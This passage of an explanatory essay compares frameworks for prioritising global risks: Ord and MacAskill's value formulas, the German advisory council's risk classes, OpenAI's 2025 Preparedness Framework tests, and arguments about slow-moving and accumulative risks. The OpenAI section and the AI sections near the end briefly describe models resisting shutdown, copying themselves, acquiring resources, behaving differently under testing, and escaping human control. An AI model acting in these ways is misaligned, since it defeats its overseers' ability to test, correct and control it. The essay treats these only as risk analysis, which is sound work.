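| Enhancement | Every year is better by a fraction f | f × A × D | +10 |
| Lower existential risk now | The chance of survival rises by a fraction f | f × A × D | +10 |

The formulas matter mainly because they show how each value changes with the length of the future. If the same future lasted a billion years, an advancement of one year would still be worth 11 units, but the enhancement and the reduction in existential risk would each be worth 10,000. Ord concludes that advancing progress across the board can hardly compete with reducing existential risk. If the future lasts a million years, bringing everything forward by one year is worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one in a million. He thinks improving the chance of survival by that much is much easier, since bringing everything forward by a year might take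 something like a year's work by everyone alive.

The value of advancements and speed-ups also depends on what ends humanity. If the sun burns out on a fixed date, reaching better times sooner leaves more time to enjoy them. If a dangerous technology ends humanity, faster progress may bring that forward too, and then people lose some years. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that knowing so little about which of these is true undermines the usual case for advancing progress. He suggests learning more about how progress and extinction are connected, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. The one exception in the simple model is that an advancement can be worth having even when the end date moves, if moving forward by a year also means skipping a year's worth of risk.

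Ord applies a similar test, though he has no separate factor for contingency. If a speed-up was going to happen anyway, the person who starts it only makes it start sooner, so it counts as an advancement. He thinks the agricultural revolution was probably an advancement, since it happened independently in at least five parts of the world. Scholars disagree about whether the industrial revolution would have happened anyway. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so it may have been a true speed-up. A scientific discovery is rarely a permanent gain, because someone else would usually have made it later. The best candidates for permanent gains are irreplaceable things saved from destruction. The best candidates for enhancements are improvements to humanity's values shortly before a lock-in, a state in which institutions or values become fixed for a very long time.

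He argues that reducing existential risk passes the test more easily because an existential catastrophe is by definition irreversible. But preventing one catastrophe may not be enough to secure a long future. If another would destroy civilisation 500 years later, preventing the first would add 500 years instead of a million. Ord's comparison avoids this problem by treating near-term risk as a single event at the start and assuming that a long future follows.

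The formulas also show where Ord and MacAskill disagree. In an endnote quoted in Lifland's *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimates that the expected value of civilisation continuing is less than 1 percent of the value of the best feasible future. According to the same note, Ord thinks humanity has about an even chance of achieving something close to the best future if it avoids major catastrophe over the next few centuries.

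MacAskill's figure implies that improving the futures in which humanity survives could in principle multiply their value more than a hundredfold, while Ord's implies that it could do little more than double their value. Removing a 20 percent risk of extinction would multiply the value of the future by 1.25 on either view. MacAskill therefore has much more reason to look for enhancements, and he describes his essay series *Better Futures* (2025) as exploring how to make such improvements, as a complement to preventing catastrophes. The figures don't show whether anyone knows how to bring these improvements about, which is a question of tractability.

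### Criticism of the framework

Few people have written about SPC as a method. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *SPC framework*, lists only three posts, one of which is a link to the technical report. Most of the criticism is in reviews of MacAskill's book.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, calls the framework a fairly useful way to break down the value of long-term work, particularly work that isn't aimed at existential risk. But he complains that MacAskill gives numbers for significance, persistence or contingency in only a few places. Ord's *The Precipice*, by contrast, has a table of estimates that readers can dispute. Lifland fears that readers could finish MacAskill's book with little idea whether to work on AI, technological progress or clean energy, and that critics will struggle to find where they disagree with it.

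In a comment on the review, MacAskill praised it as constructive criticism but said he was too busy to engage fully. In earlier comments, which Lifland quotes, he had explained that he was writing for people who doubt that anyone can improve the long-term future at all. He said that setting priorities would have taken another few books, and that a version for effective altruists would have had many more numbers. This explains why the book has so few estimates, but the estimates are still missing. One commenter defended leaving them out because readers treat speculative figures as more solid than they are, citing Ord's estimate of a one in six total existential risk. Lifland agreed about the danger but preferred to publish the numbers and teach people to distrust them.

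A more basic doubt is whether anything people do on purpose scores highly on all three factors. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, finds no convincing historical example in MacAskill's book. He concentrates on the abolition of slavery, MacAskill's longest example. MacAskill thinks slavery might still exist today without the early abolitionists, and cites the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who regards the British antislavery movement as an accident that might easily never have happened. He also reports the historian David Eltis's opposing view that the spread of liberal ideas made abolition very likely.

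Plant points out that in other movements for rights, many people had the same ideas at about the same time, which suggests that activists brought change forward by decades. He writes that even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, that would be a magnificent achievement but would not show that anyone can influence the world a million years from now. In SPC terms, if slavery's absence lasts a million years and would otherwise have begun 300 years later, its contingency is 0.0003.

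A small chance of a permanent difference can change this result. Suppose that without the abolitionists, there was a 99 percent chance that slavery would have ended 300 years later than it did, and a 1 percent chance that it would have lasted for another million years. The expected difference is 0.99 × 300 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,300 years, and 97 percent of it comes from the 1 percent chance. A defender of MacAskill can therefore accept that Plant is probably right about abolition and still call abolition enormously important.

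This defence makes the whole estimate depend on a number nobody can check. Jakob raises the same difficulty about the framework in general. Outcomes with a probability of 1 to 5 percent may determine the answer if they are at least a hundred times larger than the most likely ones, and good data on them are the hardest to find. The problem is worst for attempts to change values or institutions. There is less doubt that extinction would make a permanent difference, so the argument there is mostly about how probable it is.

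Plant also says people could reasonably expect to succeed where others failed if something is different now, but he thinks appeals to AI sound like special pleading, because every generation believes its own time is special. MacAskill, however, has since argued in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to let people have a lasting effect on the course of the future, and that extinction is not the only case in which such effects are predictable. His claim is about the future, so a lack of past successes counts against it only if the coming decades are like the past.

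Historians may also disagree about which event caused a change. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) accuses MacAskill of explaining abolition through moral campaigners such as the Quaker Benjamin Lay while neglecting revolution, war and buyouts of slave owners. It says he leaves out Abraham Lincoln and the Haitian revolutionary leader Toussaint Louverture, and treats slave revolts mainly as a help or hindrance to moral change.

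If Crooked Timber is right, MacAskill may have overestimated how much depended on the campaigners. But the formula allows for more than one cause. If abolition needed both the campaigns and the revolts, each has a contingency of 1. If either would have been enough, each has a contingency of 0, even though abolition would not have happened without at least one of them. Contingency therefore cannot be used to divide the credit for abolition among the people who fought for it. A funder choosing between risks has an easier task, because it needs to estimate only the difference its own grant would make, given what everyone else would do anyway.

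## Speed and reversibility in government and company risk frameworks

Funders compare risks to find out where their next grant would do the most good. Governments and companies also have to decide whether to ban a substance or release a product, and some use speed and reversibility to do so without estimating how much value is at stake. They use irreversibility to put a risk on a list or in a class with its own rules, rather than to multiply its importance by some number.

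### The German Advisory Council's criteria

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) has advised the German federal government since 1992. Its 1998 report, *World in Transition*, sorts global environmental risks into classes and matches each class with ways of managing it. Ortwin Renn, a council member, and Andreas Klinke, an associate researcher, were mainly responsible for the classification. They explain the method in detail in *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999), and judge each risk by eight criteria.

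| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Extent of damage | How much harm the hazard could do |
| Probability of occurrence | How likely that harm is |
| Incertitude | How much remains unknown about damage and probability |
| Ubiquity | How widely the harm spreads geographically |
| Persistency | How long the harm lasts |
| Reversibility | Whether people can restore the earlier state |
| Delay effect | How long the damage takes to appear after the event that triggers it |
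| Potential of mobilisation | How far the risk offends people's interests and values, and so causes conflict or fear |

Persistency resembles MacAskill's persistence, but Klinke and Renn include it out of fairness to later generations, just as they include ubiquity out of fairness among people alive now. It also differs from irreversibility, because persistent damage can be reversible. A felled forest, for example, might take centuries to grow back by itself but only decades if people replant it.

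The delay effect is easy to confuse with a slow speed of onset. A slow onset gives people time to stop a catastrophe, but a long delay may not. If a chemical causes cancer thirty years after exposure, a ban in the twentieth year protects people who have not yet been exposed but does little for those who have.

Klinke and Renn first use the criteria to place each risk in a normal, intermediate or intolerable area. Risks in the normal area are well understood, have little potential for catastrophe and do mostly reversible damage. For these, Klinke and Renn recommend ordinary risk-benefit analysis, which multiplies probability by damage. In the other two areas, they think risk aversion is reasonable because knowledge is poor and very bad surprises are possible.

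Suppose a region's roads kill about ten people a year, and a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million. Both cause ten expected deaths a year, so a regulator who considered only expected deaths would treat them alike. The council's scheme places the plant outside the normal area because of its extreme potential for damage, so the regulator has to use different methods.

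In its response to the report, Germany's federal government gave examples of each area (Bundesregierung, 2000). It placed household waste dumps in the normal area, dams in the intermediate area, and a nuclear winter and a collapse of ocean circulation in the intolerable area. For intolerable risks, a ban is usually the right response unless society agrees to accept the danger for the sake of the benefits. The council dealt with this area only in passing and concentrated on the intermediate one, which limits the scheme's use for ranking existential risks. A ban also cannot be applied to a nuclear winter itself, so a government can only try to prevent the war that would cause it.

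### Six classes and their strategies

Eight criteria would give 256 combinations even if each were scored only high or low. Klinke and Renn argue that many of these combinations rarely or never occur. They use six classes, named after figures in Greek mythology, and assign a risk to a class when it reaches an extreme on one or more criteria.

| Class | Probability | Damage | Other deciding feature | Examples | First priority |
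|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Low | High | None | Nuclear power plants, dams, meteorite impacts | Reduce the potential for disaster |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | None | Earthquakes, AIDS, nuclear early warning systems | Find out the probability |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | None | BSE (mad cow disease), some genetic engineering | Apply strict precaution |
| Pandora's box | Uncertain | Uncertain | High persistency | Long-lived organic pollutants | Develop substitutes |
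| Cassandra | High | High | Long delay | Gradual climate change, loss of biodiversity | Strengthen long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Low | Low | High potential of mobilisation | Electromagnetic fields | Build public confidence |

The first priority for each class of risk is to address what makes it difficult to manage. Operators of a Damocles technology already know roughly how likely an accident is, so more research on the odds would help less than a safer substitute or a design that limits the damage. Measures that make the system more resilient, such as backup equipment, come next, followed by emergency planning. For a Cyclops risk, the probability is the largest unknown, so research and international monitoring come first. Until those produce results, Klinke and Renn recommend strict liability (making whoever creates the risk pay for the damage even without fault) and compulsory insurance.

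Nobody can confidently estimate the damage or probability of Pythia and Pandora risks. Regulators therefore restrict where and how people use the hazard while scientists study it. Harm from Pandora risks may also spread everywhere and persist, so finding a substitute is the first priority.

Scientists know both the probability and the damage of Cassandra risks, but few people act on them. Klinke and Renn think that if the damage came sooner, the authorities would certainly intervene. The delay makes people feel safe and assume that someone will find a remedy in time, and short election periods give politicians little reason to challenge that assumption. Ord sees the delay as a reason to give the risk less priority today, because he expects more help later.

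A single source of harm can fall into several classes. Klinke and Renn put gradual climate change in the Cassandra class and sudden, self-reinforcing warming in Pythia, while the Bundesregierung reports that the council put a possible collapse of the Gulf Stream in Cyclops. The classes therefore apply to particular routes to harm. "Climate change" is too broad to classify, as "AI" or "pandemics" would be.

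The Cyclops class also includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Klinke and Renn cite a study by the Peace Research Institute in Frankfurt that found considerable functional and maintenance problems in Russia's early warning system. The damage from a nuclear war started by a false alarm is easier to estimate than its probability, which depends on how people maintain the equipment and respond to its warnings. Someone who accepted this classification would put little trust in a figure such as Ord's 1 in 1,000 and would fund research to improve it.

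The classes are not ranked by priority. The German government welcomed the scheme as potentially very helpful in discussions of priorities, but noted that a risk's class doesn't by itself settle whether the risk is acceptable. The class shows what kind of work to fund, but not whether the next million euros should go to a Damocles risk or a Cassandra one, so the scheme is more useful for judging tractability than importance.

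### One substance followed through the scheme

Klinke and Renn use an imaginary chemical to show how a risk can change class. People use the chemical in many countries, it is highly persistent, and there are reasonable grounds to think its effects are irreversible. It starts in the Pandora's box class, near the top of the intermediate area, because the range of plausible damage extends into the intolerable area. Regulators can study the chemical further and limit its use.

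If research confirms that the chemical is persistent or its effects irreversible, regulators should replace or ban it. But if many years have passed between exposure and harm, a ban would come too late to have much direct effect. The risk then moves towards Cassandra, and the task becomes persuading governments and companies to act on the remaining danger.

Suppose instead that regulators keep the chemical from spreading everywhere. The risk moves to Pythia because its probability and damage are both still uncertain. If further studies then show that the damage is measurable and too large for the normal area, the risk moves to Cyclops.

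A Cyclops risk joins Damocles if its probability turns out to be low. If the probability is high, the risk moves to Cassandra when the damage is delayed, and a ban or rapid replacement follows when it is not. Technical measures that cut the damage to an ordinary level would move the risk directly to the normal area. If the potential for disaster stays high despite such measures, society has to decide whether the benefits are worth a small chance of great harm.

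Even when a risk has been successfully reduced, people may not believe it. Klinke and Renn compare this to the uproar in Germany over the "Castor" transports of nuclear waste, where they judge the health risk from radiation to be low. A regulator facing such disbelief may ban something that is no longer very dangerous. The risk has then moved into the Medusa class, for which they recommend giving the public more control over how the authorities regulate the risk.

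Several of these moves happen even though the chemical has not changed. A hazard moves from Pythia to Cyclops when scientists learn how bad the damage could be, which may make the risk look worse. A change of class is not always progress, because the class describes what people know about a hazard as much as the hazard itself.

Klinke and Renn want the public to help choose the criteria and decide how much of one to trade for another and how to live with the remaining uncertainty. They regard all three as value judgements and don't think experts can make them alone.

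### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used speed and reversibility to decide which dangers to put on its main list. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, concerns advanced AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is far below existential catastrophe, and a disaster could reach it without being global.

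A capability became a "tracked category" if the risk it created met all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** there is a plausible scenario in which the harm reaches the threshold.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost and with the same kind of attacker, using the tools available in 2021 and no frontier AI.
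5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

OpenAI credited Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* with informing these criteria in part.

The third test sets a minimum level of importance. The second test concerns how well OpenAI can detect a dangerous capability, not how easily anyone can reduce the danger. For biological weapons, OpenAI's evaluations covered sensitive information at five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent.

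The fourth test resembles MacAskill's contingency, since both compare an outcome with what would otherwise happen. But OpenAI's baseline was a world without frontier AI, so a capability could count as net new even if rival companies already offered it. OpenAI considered rivals at a later step, where it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if that did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

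The fifth test has an "or" in it, so it excludes less than its name suggests.

| | A feasible remedy exists | No feasible remedy exists |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm felt immediately | Passes | Passes |
| Severe harm felt later | Fails | Passes |

The test excludes a risk only if the harm is slow and can be remedied. A cyberattack that shuts down a country's banks therefore passes even if engineers can restore every system within a month, and so does a slow harm that nobody can remedy. The test measures speed from when the outcome occurs, so it does not account for how much warning comes beforehand, which Ord's "sharp" measures.

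### What the 2025 revision changed

OpenAI tracked three categories under the new criteria, each with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reached the High threshold needed adequate safeguards before release. A model that reached the Critical threshold also needed them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

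| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
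| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research and development |

One way to cross the Critical threshold in the self-improvement category is to sustain, for several months, a pace at which advances as large as the one between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models take a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024. OpenAI feared that new risks would then appear faster than its staff could find and reduce them. This agrees with Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' point that what counts as fast depends on how quickly institutions can react.

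Self-improvement had previously been part of a broader category called model autonomy. OpenAI separated it because it posed a plausible, net new risk of a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track. Although this danger comes from speed, OpenAI also justified the change by calling the risk "potentially irremediable". The acceleration might take months and do no visible damage at first, but people might be unable to regain control afterwards.

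OpenAI moved the other parts of model autonomy to a new list of research categories, which are capabilities it would study but not yet track. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Another is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI said its accounts of how these capabilities could cause harm were not yet mature enough to justify tracking them.

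OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological capabilities a research category because the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is extensive and classified, materials and equipment are hard to get, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. None of these reasons concerns the speed or permanence of the harm, and a nuclear explosion would easily pass the fifth test. A danger can still leave the tracked list if a company cannot properly study how much its models contribute to it.

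OpenAI removed persuasion, meaning the use of AI to manipulate people's beliefs, from the framework. It said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that persuasion risks did not fit criteria aimed at its specific definition of severe harm, which concerns the number of victims and the cost. OpenAI did not cite speed as a reason, although persuasion might have failed that test too, since propaganda usually works gradually. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published the same day, assigns these risks to OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

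OpenAI later wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction (including nuclear ones), loss of control over AI and, once again, harmful manipulation. OpenAI uses it alongside the older framework, but its threshold is much lower and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

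OpenAI therefore has two lists of serious risks, and only one includes manipulation. OpenAI does not yet treat manipulation like the other risks on that list. It sets out three levels of capability for each of the others but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better against influence operations than testing before release.

### What a pass-or-fail test leaves out

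An extreme result on one test does not make up for failing another. Suppose one use of AI has a 10 percent chance of costing the world $1 trillion over ten years, but governments could prevent all the damage if they noticed it early and acted. Another use has a 1 percent chance of causing an immediate $200 billion loss. The slow risk fails OpenAI's fifth test because a remedy exists, while the immediate one passes.

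Governments may not use a remedy even if one exists. If they have an even chance of acting in time, the slow risk has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $50 billion, compared with 0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion for the fast risk. The screen therefore admits the fast risk and excludes the slow one, even though the slow one's expected cost is 25 times as large.

Klinke and Renn's account of Cassandra risks explains why this mistake is likely. People who face delayed damage tend to believe that someone will find a remedy before it arrives. An assessor who shares that belief will call the harm remediable, and the test will then exclude the kind of risk that people already neglect. Rewording the test could reduce this problem, for example by having the assessor judge how likely people are to apply a remedy in time instead of whether a feasible one exists.

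The council's scheme avoids part of the difficulty by giving slow, well-understood risks their own class. Sorting risks this way changes how people respond to them but keeps them under consideration, whereas screening can exclude them. Neither method is well suited to accumulative AI risk, in which many small harms combine into a large one, if assessors look at each harm separately and find none of them extreme.

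Screening can also miss risk factors, which cause harm indirectly. OpenAI's research categories partly allow for this by including capabilities that may do no direct harm but could weaken its safeguards, such as a model's ability to perform differently in testing than in real use. If a model did this, OpenAI would either adopt a testing method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. A capability could therefore affect the company's decisions without passing all five tests.

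A yes-or-no test of irreversibility also cannot distinguish between existential catastrophes caused by engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI, because every existential catastrophe is permanent by definition. The risks differ in reversibility only at earlier stages, such as whether people can recall a released virus or shut down an AI system that has begun to copy itself.

### Why an institution might screen anyway

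The speed and reversibility of a potential harm affect what a company needs to do before it releases a product. The company can watch for trouble and respond after release if the harm would appear slowly and people could repair it, but only work done beforehand will help if the harm would be immediate or permanent.

Suppose a product has a 5 percent chance of doing $100 million of damage, and safeguards costing $2 million would prevent it. If the company could notice the problem after release and limit the total loss to $10 million, the expected loss without safeguards would be 0.05 × $10 million = $0.5 million, so the safeguards would not be worth buying. If nobody could limit the damage, the expected loss would be $5 million, and they would be worth buying. The safeguards become worth buying when the loss that remains after any repair exceeds $40 million.

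So a cut-off can be sensible even though reversibility is a matter of degree, because the company must either buy the safeguards or not. But $40 million is the right cut-off only for this product. If the chance of damage were 1 percent, the loss would have to exceed $200 million to make the safeguards worth buying, so even permanent harm of $100 million would not be enough. A fixed test for every product can only approximate this calculation. It works best when the harms that pass are so large that the exact cut-off hardly matters, which is a reason to combine it with a high severity threshold, as OpenAI did.

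Screening also requires less information than estimating value. Chemists may be able to show that a pollutant lasts for decades in soil before anyone knows whether it is poisonous. A regulator who waited for reliable estimates of probability and damage might get them only after the pollutant had spread around the world. For Pandora's box hazards like this one, people can act early on the basis of persistency.

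A company may also want rules that are hard to bend. A team that wants to release a profitable model could argue for slightly lower estimates of probability or damage, and several small reductions might reverse a numerical ranking. It is harder to argue that an irreparable harm is repairable. OpenAI's process still left a good deal to judgement. The company chose its categories through what it called a holistic assessment, an internal group of its leaders reviewed the threats, and OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject that group's recommendations on safeguards.

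Any institution that screens risks needs someone to take responsibility for the ones it leaves out. OpenAI assigned the risk of persuasion to the people who write and enforce its usage rules. WBGU recommended a United Nations Risk Assessment Panel for global risks that no single government would handle. The German federal government lists a similar body among WBGU's proposals for Cassandra risks, whose damage would come long after the governments that could prevent it had left office.

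## The case for giving slow-moving risks more weight

Klinke and Renn thought people ignore Cassandra risks because the damage takes so long to arrive. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer writing a doctorate at University College London, suspected that people who study global catastrophes have a similar weakness. If she is right, researchers prioritize sudden risks partly because they are drawn to dramatic problems, even if there is merit to the argument that sudden risks leave little time to respond.

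### Kuhlemann's typology

In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, Kuhlemann (2018) divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. Nathaniel Cooke, who summarises her argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three features of each.

| | Sexy risks | Unsexy risks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Neat: the problem has a clear home in one or a few disciplines | Messy: the problem crosses disciplines, and no existing institution deals with it |
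| Onset | Sudden, within hours or at most a few years | Gradual, often through hidden damage to goods that everyone shares |
| Driver | Technology, as the cause, the only solution or both | Behaviour and attitudes, so prevention may require radical social change |
| Examples | Asteroid impacts, pandemics, a hostile AI takeover | Climate change, overpopulation |

Kuhlemann blames the neglect of unsexy risks on complexity, cognitive biases and a conceited failure of imagination. Complexity makes a problem hard to study, explain and fund. The conceit concerns technology, since a story in which an invention destroys humanity flatters human ingenuity almost as much as one in which an invention saves everybody, and a story about ordinary habits does not. In a conference talk, Kuhlemann (2018) added that people often play down an unsexy risk or relabel it as another kind of problem, and that these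 risks may be far more urgent than some or all of the sexy ones.

Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, suggest a related reason. Modern accounts of catastrophe resemble the ancient flood myth, in which one disaster arrives from outside and a few people with foreknowledge survive. Slow damage from within society makes a poorer story. They add that the resemblance doesn't show the modern accounts are wrong.

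Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, which she calls the most unsexy and pervasive global catastrophic risk. According to Cooke, the vast majority of researchers in the field don't take it seriously as one. Kuhlemann could reply that her theory predicts this. But researchers would also ignore overpopulation if they had examined it and found the danger small, so their lack of interest can't show which explanation is right. The typology gives a reason to check whether people have dismissed a slow risk too quickly, but it can't replace that check.

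The three marks also don't always occur together. Antibiotic resistance builds up over decades and depends heavily on how doctors and patients behave, but it falls fairly clearly within medicine. Kuhlemann classes pandemics as sudden, whereas Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, treat Covid-19 as a slow crisis because people could see it coming. The United States did not react when the World Health Organization named Europe as the new hot spot, and after the first deaths on the West Coast the mayor of New York was still telling people to stick to their routines. A risk can count as slow or sudden depending on whether one measures how fast the damage spreads or how long people have had to notice it.

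### How slow risks escape a response

Boin and colleagues, who study how governments manage crises, call such threats creeping crises. A creeping crisis endangers widely shared values or the systems that keep people alive. It develops over time and in several places, and smaller events foreshadow it. Attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities do too little about it. Under this definition, the danger and the attention people pay to it need not grow together.

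One reason people underestimate slow-moving risks is that they get used to gradual change and adjust their idea of what is normal. Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 3 percent a year. Someone who compares it with the stock of ten years ago will see a fall of 26 percent, and the same fall a decade later. After fifty years, 78 percent of the fish will be gone. A rule that required action whenever the stock fell by a third within ten years would never have applied.

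Slow risks may also lack an event that draws everyone's attention at once. Boin and colleagues describe how American politicians avoided speaking about AIDS for years, until the death of the film star Rock Hudson in 1985 led the Reagan administration to treat it as a major health crisis. In the Netherlands, experts had long warned about organised crime, but politicians did not make it a priority. In September 2019 an assassin killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer acting for a witness against a gang leader, and the next day politicians professed to be shocked.

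Smaller disasters don't reliably fill this gap, because people may mistake a symptom for the whole problem. Once a hospital contains an outbreak of resistant bacteria, for example, attention moves on while doctors continue to overprescribe antibiotics. Ord's "sharp" criterion gives a risk lower priority if warning shots are likely, because they can prompt more work on it. That reason no longer applies if people treat the warning as an isolated incident.

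A creeping crisis may also be nobody's responsibility. Risk managers deal with dangers that everyone has agreed to call risks, and emergency services deal with crises that have broken out, but a creeping crisis fits neither description. A politician who takes it up will be blamed if the response fails, and may expect the crisis to break out only after the next change of government.

Neglect of slow-moving risks is not always due to bias. Boin and colleagues point out that a society may recognise a creeping crisis and choose to live with it because many people depend on its causes, such as cheap antibiotics or petrol cars. Better information will not end that kind of neglect. Boin and colleagues also see risks in acting early. Some threats disappear on their own, and a government that imposes drastic measures while the danger is still uncertain can quickly lose the public's trust.

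### Boring apocalypses and systemic risk

None of these mechanisms shows that a slow process could end civilisation. Liu, Lauta and Maas try to show this in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They object that research on existential risk usually looks for a single event that leads directly to disaster. Such an event would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but they think a catastrophe could also happen without one.

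They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure is the contact between them. An earthquake becomes a disaster only where people live in an earthquake zone in buildings that cannot withstand it. Cooke describes the formula as a reminder of what to look for and warns against expecting to plug numbers into it.

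A simplified example shows why vulnerability could matter a great deal. Suppose the world faces ten separate hazards this century. Each has a 10 percent chance of occurring and, given how fragile society is, a 2 percent chance of destroying civilisation if it does. The total risk is about 10 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2 percent. Removing one hazard cuts this by 0.2 percentage points, while halving society's fragility cuts it by a full point. This advantage exists only if the same weakness makes all ten hazards worse, and halving fragility might cost far more than removing a hazard.

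Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities partly by how people are at fault, which suggests what lawmakers could do about them. Some come from omission, such as having no defence against asteroids. Others come from negligence, such as growing the same few staple crops everywhere, or from intention, such as keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning. Liu and colleagues also fear that a technical fix can become a symbolic gesture. A government that pays for AI safety research or vaccine factories may feel it has dealt with the danger and leave the harder institutional problems alone.

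Advocates of giving slow-moving risks more weight cite historical evidence that past civilisations often collapsed slowly, through many interacting causes, and that even small shocks could destabilise a vulnerable society. Humanity survived all of these collapses, so although they are good evidence that a society can fail without a spectacular hazard, they are weak evidence about extinction or a permanent worldwide collapse.

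The modern world might be different because its parts depend on one another. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, identify three trends that make it more vulnerable. Connections are multiplying. The yearly number of air passengers, for example, rose from 2 billion to 4 billion between 2000 and 2019. Diversity is falling, including in the crops people eat. And people rely on technical systems that no individual fully understands. The first trend is like tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. A long run of small shocks that do little harm is therefore poor evidence that a large one would also do little.

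Arnscheidt and colleagues add two further elements, amplification and latent risk. Amplification occurs when society's reaction makes the original harm much larger, as when countries respond to rising food prices by restricting trade, which drives prices up further. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. For example, humanity has already burned much of the easily reached coal and oil. This depletion does little harm to an industrial society that can drill deeper, but it could stop survivors of a collapse from industrialising again. Scrap metal from ruined cities would make other parts of rebuilding easier.

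In this account, a slow trend often weakens a system and a sudden event then makes it collapse, so ranking one risk against the other may be a mistake. Arnscheidt and colleagues prefer to describe a single global catastrophic risk with many contributors. They do not claim that these contributors usually lead to extinction, which they call a high bar, although a collapse could leave scattered groups too small to survive later misfortunes.

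### Losing control of AI gradually

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Under the decisive hypothesis, a very capable system causes a catastrophe abruptly, for example by escaping control and overpowering humanity. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms that interact. Manipulated information and mass surveillance erode trust, automated attacks weaken infrastructure, and economic disruption deepens political conflict. Each harm makes the others harder to repair. Eventually, a shock that a more resilient society would have absorbed leads to irreversible collapse.

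Kasirzadeh's scenario still has a trigger, but removing it would achieve little, since another would probably come along. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a path that needs no trigger. They begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People who can withhold their labour or taxes have some power even where their votes count for little.

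As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more kinds of work, firms that replace their staff outcompete firms that don't. Wages then make up less of the economy's income, and governments can raise more of their revenue from AI and less from citizens, which gives them less reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated or content. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, which shapes what people want from politics. When people lose influence in one area, they lose it faster in the others, since economic power brings political influence, which in turn shapes the rules for the economy. Humans may eventually be unable to recover control, even though no AI system ever seized it and every step looked reasonable to whoever took it.

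Arnscheidt and colleagues cite both works for the idea that AI could lead to catastrophe by destabilising society, well before anyone builds a system with general human-level ability.

One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that societies also repair damage. Suppose AI adds 5 units of social damage a year, people repair 10 percent of the existing damage each year, and civilisation collapses at 80 units. The damage levels off at 50 units, where repair equals new damage, so civilisation doesn't collapse. If the rate of repair then falls to 5 percent, the damage heads towards 100 units and passes 80 after 18 years, even though AI still adds only 5 units a year. A long list of harms is therefore not enough to support the hypothesis without evidence that the harms also weaken courts, elections, journalism and other means of repair.

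Gradual disempowerment faces a different objection. If AI systems reliably do what people ask, people could ask them to watch for and help prevent a loss of human influence. Voters could also tax the owners of AI and share out the proceeds while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country that slows down to keep people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't, so competing countries may each continue even if both can see where they are heading. The strength of this answer depends on whether a few governments could agree to slow down together, and whether they would do so before their citizens lost the power to make them.

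### Does a slow risk leave time to act?

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that slow risks leave time to notice and correct mistakes. Boin and colleagues acknowledge that a creeping crisis gives the authorities "a precious commodity: time to act", but add that the time makes no difference if the authorities don't realise it is running out.

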